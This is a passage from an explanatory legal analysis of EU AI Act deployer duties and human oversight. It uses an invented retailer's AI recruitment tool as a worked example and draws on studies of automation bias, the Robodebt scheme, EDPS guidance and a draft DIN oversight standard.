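A deployer must take technical and organisational measures to use the system according to its instructions, and must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. A job title alone does not give someone that authority, as a case in the EDPS's *TechDispatch #2/2025* (2025) illustrates. Between 2014 and 2019, Poland's employment services used an algorithm to sort job seekers into three categories, which determined how much help they got. Advisers were formally allowed to override the result, but they had heavy workloads and too little training, and some local managers discouraged or prohibited overrides. Under Article 26(2), an adviser in that position would lack both authority and support.

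The European Commission's text of the article lists further duties. The deployer must:

- ensure that any input data it controls is relevant and sufficiently representative for the system's intended purpose
- monitor the system on the basis of the instructions for use
- keep the logs that the system generates automatically, as far as it controls them, for at least six months unless other law provides otherwise
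- inform workers' representatives and the affected workers before using the system on them in the workplace
- inform people if it uses an Annex III system to make decisions about them, or to help make them
- cooperate with the authorities

Public authorities must also check that the system is in the EU database, and may not use it if it isn't. Financial institutions meet the monitoring duty by complying with the governance rules in financial services law.

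If a deployer has reason to think that a system may endanger health, safety or fundamental rights even when staff follow the instructions, it must suspend use and, without undue delay, inform the provider or distributor and the market surveillance authority. After a serious incident, it must immediately inform the provider first, then the importer or distributor and the authorities. An employer could only meet these duties if someone looked at how the system behaves over time. Recruiters who approved applications one by one and never told each other what they saw might not notice a reason to suspend the system.

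A company that breaches Article 26 risks a fine of up to €15 million or 3% of its worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Chapter XII*. For a retailer with a turnover of €2 billion, the maximum would be €60 million. For small and medium-sized companies, the maximum is the lower of the two amounts.

### When the instructions require review

Article 13 requires the provider to supply complete, correct and clear instructions. According to a recital reproduced on artificialintelligenceact.eu, the information for deployers should also cover the relevant human oversight measures. These include any measures the provider leaves to the deployer, which Article 26(1) makes binding.

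If the instructions for a recruitment tool said that a trained recruiter must read each application before the employer rejects it, an employer that skipped this step would breach Article 26(1). No article of the Act requires the step itself, so the duty would come from the provider's decision to require it for that product.

Article 26(3) leaves the deployer free to organise its own resources and activities, but only "for the purpose of implementing the human oversight measures indicated by the provider". The employer could therefore decide which recruiters read the applications, and when. It probably could not have them read a sample instead of every application, because that would be a different measure. If the instructions required only that recruiters "regularly review" the rankings, the employer would have much more choice.

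Article 14(3) requires the oversight measures that a provider leaves to the deployer to be "appropriate to be implemented by the deployer". An instruction to approve each closure of the gas valve within two seconds would fail that test. Reading every job application would be expensive but possible, and a provider may be tempted to require review of every case because the deployer pays for it. An employer should therefore check the instructions before it buys the tool.

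Article 26(3) leaves the deployer's duties under other laws intact, so the provider's instructions cannot reduce them. Even if a provider wrote that no human review was necessary, Article 22 of the GDPR might still prevent an employer from rejecting job applicants automatically.

### An invented example: 10,000 applications

Suppose a retailer receives 10,000 applications for trainee jobs and ranks them with an AI tool. The top 1,000 applicants get a telephone interview, and the rest get a rejection email. The tool's instructions require effective oversight but don't specify how many applications a person must read. The retailer holds the rejection emails until its recruiters have finished checking, and it considers two plans.

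Under the first plan, recruiters read every application. At three minutes each, that takes 500 hours, or twelve and a half weeks of full-time work for one person.

Under the second plan, they read the 500 applications on each side of the cut-off, which takes 50 hours. They also read a random 5% of the other 9,000, or 450 applications, which takes another 22.5 hours. HIIG, a research institute in Berlin, found in a case study of lending that human judgement was indispensable "particularly in ambiguous cases", which offers some support for concentrating on borderline cases.

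The table assumes recruiters recognise six in ten of the errors they see. In the last three rows, the tool has wrongly placed qualified applicants far below the cut-off.

| | Read everything | Read borderline cases and a 5% sample |
|---|---|---|
| Time | 500 hours | 72.5 hours |
| Errors close to the cut-off | Recruiters see all of them | Recruiters see all of them |
| 100 unrelated errors | Recruiters see all 100 and correct about 60 | Recruiters see about 5 and correct about 3 |
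| One fault that affects 600 people whose CVs have two columns | Recruiters correct about 360, or all 600 if someone spots the pattern | Recruiters see about 30 and recognise about 18, which may be enough to reveal the fault and re-rank all 600 |
| One fault that affects 20 people with a rare diploma | Recruiters see all 20 and correct about 12 | There is a 36% chance that the sample contains none of them |

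Checking a sample takes little work and can reveal a common fault in the tool, but it does little for an individual with an unusual CV. About 97 of the 100 people with unrelated errors would still be rejected, compared with 40 under full review, so a retailer with few applicants would have little reason to forgo full review. Under the second plan, about 8,075 people would also be rejected without anyone having read their applications, which could conflict with Article 22 of the GDPR.

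Neither plan would reliably reveal discrimination if recruiters looked only at individual applications. *Automation Bias in the AI Act* gives the example of a tool that selects three of ten women and four of ten men for interview. The women's selection rate is 75% of the men's, below the provider's minimum of 80%. Each of the seven selections might look reasonable by itself. Someone has to compare the groups to see the gap, and people may still disagree about whether it is unfair.

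The second plan could therefore count as effective oversight under the AI Act if the retailer compared results across groups, investigated any problems it found in the sample and was ready to stop the tool. The plan would be harder to defend if errors were mostly isolated and did serious harm. In that case, the retailer could read more applications or stop using the tool to reject people.

### Do reviewers correct the AI's errors?

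The value of full review depends heavily on the assumption that recruiters recognise six in ten errors. Research gives no general figure, but it shows several ways reviewers fail.

In 2023, the European Commission's Joint Research Centre ran an experiment similar to the retailer's situation. *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making*, by Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues, describes how 1,411 human resources and banking professionals in Italy and Germany were asked to choose between pairs of applicants for a job or a loan. The applicants were 528 members of the public who had already done a timed arithmetic task and a game that tested whether they repaid money. Each professional made 12 choices, and their pay depended on how well one of their chosen applicants had performed.

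One group chose without AI. A second saw recommendations from a "fair" AI that ignored gender and nationality. A third used a "generic" AI that took both into account and favoured men strongly and Germans slightly. The researchers told the professionals whether relying on the AI they used could lead them to discriminate.

The professionals were as likely to follow the discriminatory AI as the fair one. Without AI, they tended to favour women. The discriminatory AI led them to favour men instead and to discriminate against Italians. The fair AI removed the gender bias but not the nationality bias.

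But even when the AI graded one applicant clearly higher, the professionals chose that applicant only about 55% of the time, although most of them would have earned more by always following the AI. Gaudeul and colleagues call this algorithm aversion, the opposite of automation bias. The professionals overrode the AI partly to choose the kind of applicant they already preferred. In follow-up interviews and workshops, participants put their company's interests before their own view of fairness and asked for better guidance on when to override.

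The experiment shows that involving a person in every decision can leave the AI's bias in place and add the person's own. It doesn't provide a detection rate for the retailer, because the professionals earned only a few euros and chose between two people with the AI's advice in front of them, whereas the retailer's recruiters would be checking a ranking.

A University of Washington experiment also found that people adopt an AI's bias. According to HCAMag's *Human decisions in recruitment mirror AI bias*, in each of four rounds participants chose three of five candidates to interview. Four of the five had equal credentials, and details such as names signalled their race. Participants had no AI advice in the first round, then received neutral, moderately biased or severely biased recommendations in later rounds. The researchers simulated the AI to control how biased it was.

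Experts in other fields also rely too much on wrong advice. The EDPS cites a 2023 study in which 27 radiologists read 50 mammograms with AI suggestions. Their accuracy fell significantly when the suggestion was wrong, and experienced radiologists were susceptible too. In a 2021 experiment with 220 clinicians, participants chose antidepressants less accurately when wrong recommendations came with limited but easily understood explanations. So adding an explanation to each ranking might not help the retailer's recruiters find its errors.

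These weaknesses affect sampling as well as full review. Under either plan, hiding the tool's ranking until recruiters had recorded their own judgement would stop them from copying it, but would not remove their biases.

### When review is only symbolic

Case-by-case review can fail, as it did in Australia's Robodebt scheme. Between 2016 and 2019, the government compared tax data with the incomes welfare recipients had reported, and sent out debt notices when the two differed. Staff were formally responsible for reviewing the notices, but according to the EDPS, many processed them without proper review because internal targets rewarded volume over accuracy.

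Verfassungsblog's essay argues that EU law is prone to this kind of symbolic involvement. It says Article 14 assumes that overseers have "almost superhuman capacities" to monitor, detect, interpret and intervene. It calls for researchers to test the quality, timing and expertise of human input instead of assuming that it works. Requiring overseers to approve more outputs would not answer the essay's criticism, because that would still depend on their abilities.

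The EDPS's guidance adopts four conditions for effective oversight from earlier research, and reviewing every case is not one of them. The overseer needs a means of intervening, relevant information, the power to override the system and intentions that fit the role. However, the EDPS considers oversight while a system is running the most consequential kind, because a person can still act before an output does harm, so the retailer has good reason to hold back its rejection emails. The EDPS also recommends that deployers treat a system as if it were operating autonomously when staff rely heavily on its recommendations.

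### Who is responsible for automation bias

In *Automation Bias in the AI Act*, Laux and Ruschemeier see a mismatch in how the Act divides responsibility for automation bias. The provider, who controls the interface and the instructions, must enable awareness of the bias, but the deployer controls other causes of it, such as workload, training and the working environment. Even if the provider put a clear warning on every screen, the retailer could still expect its recruiters to check 200 applications an hour.

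The paper argues that deployers share the duty, because courts should read Article 26(2), which requires competence, training and support, together with Article 14. This reading is plausible, but Article 26 does not mention automation bias. The paper also argues that providers should have to do more than give a warning, since Article 14 requires oversight to be effective.

Proving a breach would be difficult. One wrong decision rarely shows that a reviewer relied too much on the AI, and often nobody knows what the right decision was. *Automation Bias in the AI Act* suggests that experts could examine the conditions in which reviewers worked, including the time stamps on their decisions. If the retailer's records showed that recruiters had approved thousands of rejections at four seconds each, its claim to have reviewed every case would be hard to believe.

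The paper also quotes a European Parliament opinion from the Act's legislative history warning that a human in the loop as a corrective mechanism "is not feasible in all cases". The opinion is not law, but it is evidence against the idea that legislators assumed a person would check every output.

### Testing whether oversight works

Langer, Lazar and Baum (2025), in *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?*, compare checklists with experiments. An auditor with a checklist can easily confirm that a stop button exists and that staff have had training, but not that anyone would notice a problem and press the button. An experiment can measure whether overseers find and correct errors, but it takes time and expertise, and the results may not apply elsewhere. They suggest combining the two, for example by running an experiment when a checklist gives no clear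 answer. They warn that without concrete standards, almost any arrangement could pass as compliant.

The EDPS's *Checklist on human intervention on automated decision-making (ADM)* (2026) partly combines both methods. It is a self-assessment tool for EU institutions, not a test of legal compliance. Among other things, it suggests a maximum workload per shift, regular tests of how staff decide without the system, and audits of a fixed share of decision logs, such as 10%. It recommends that more than one person independently check decisions with legal effects or a high impact on people's rights, which is stricter than the AI Act's general rules. But it also says that if a system needs frequent human intervention to work properly, the organisation should fix the problem before putting the system into use.

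The checklist also proposes planting errors to see whether reviewers find them, provided this harms no one. The retailer could add 50 fictitious applications with known ranking errors to those its recruiters read. If they flagged only 20, the detection rate would be 40%, and full review would correct about 40 of the 100 unrelated errors in the table instead of 60. The retailer would learn more about its oversight this way than by counting approvals.

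A European standard may eventually make such tests routine. *AI trustworthiness framework* (2026), from Germany's standards body DIN, is the German edition of prEN 18229-3, the draft standard on human oversight. DIN published it on 7 August 2026 and accepted public comments until 7 October, so the text may still change. Its table of contents lists clauses on testing for automation bias, on overload and on how quickly a person must be able to react.

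The draft divides oversight measures into retrospective review, intervention triggered by an alert, and continuous monitoring. It also has a clause for cases where real-time human intervention is technically infeasible. In DIN's contents list, the only heading about preventing "unreviewed" outputs concerns remote biometric identification. This structure is consistent with the reading that Article 14 does not generally require prior approval, although individual clauses could still require it in some situations.

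The draft could also affect what providers may leave to deployers. Its clauses on the conditions for measures that the deployer carries out and on "limitations on residual risk" might restrict how far a provider can make up for a weak system by telling its customers to check everything. StandICT.eu's *AI trustworthiness framework* describes the draft as intended mainly for organisations that put AI systems on the market or into service. Deployers will have to rely more on the European Commission's separate guidelines, which the German technology association VDE expected in 2026.
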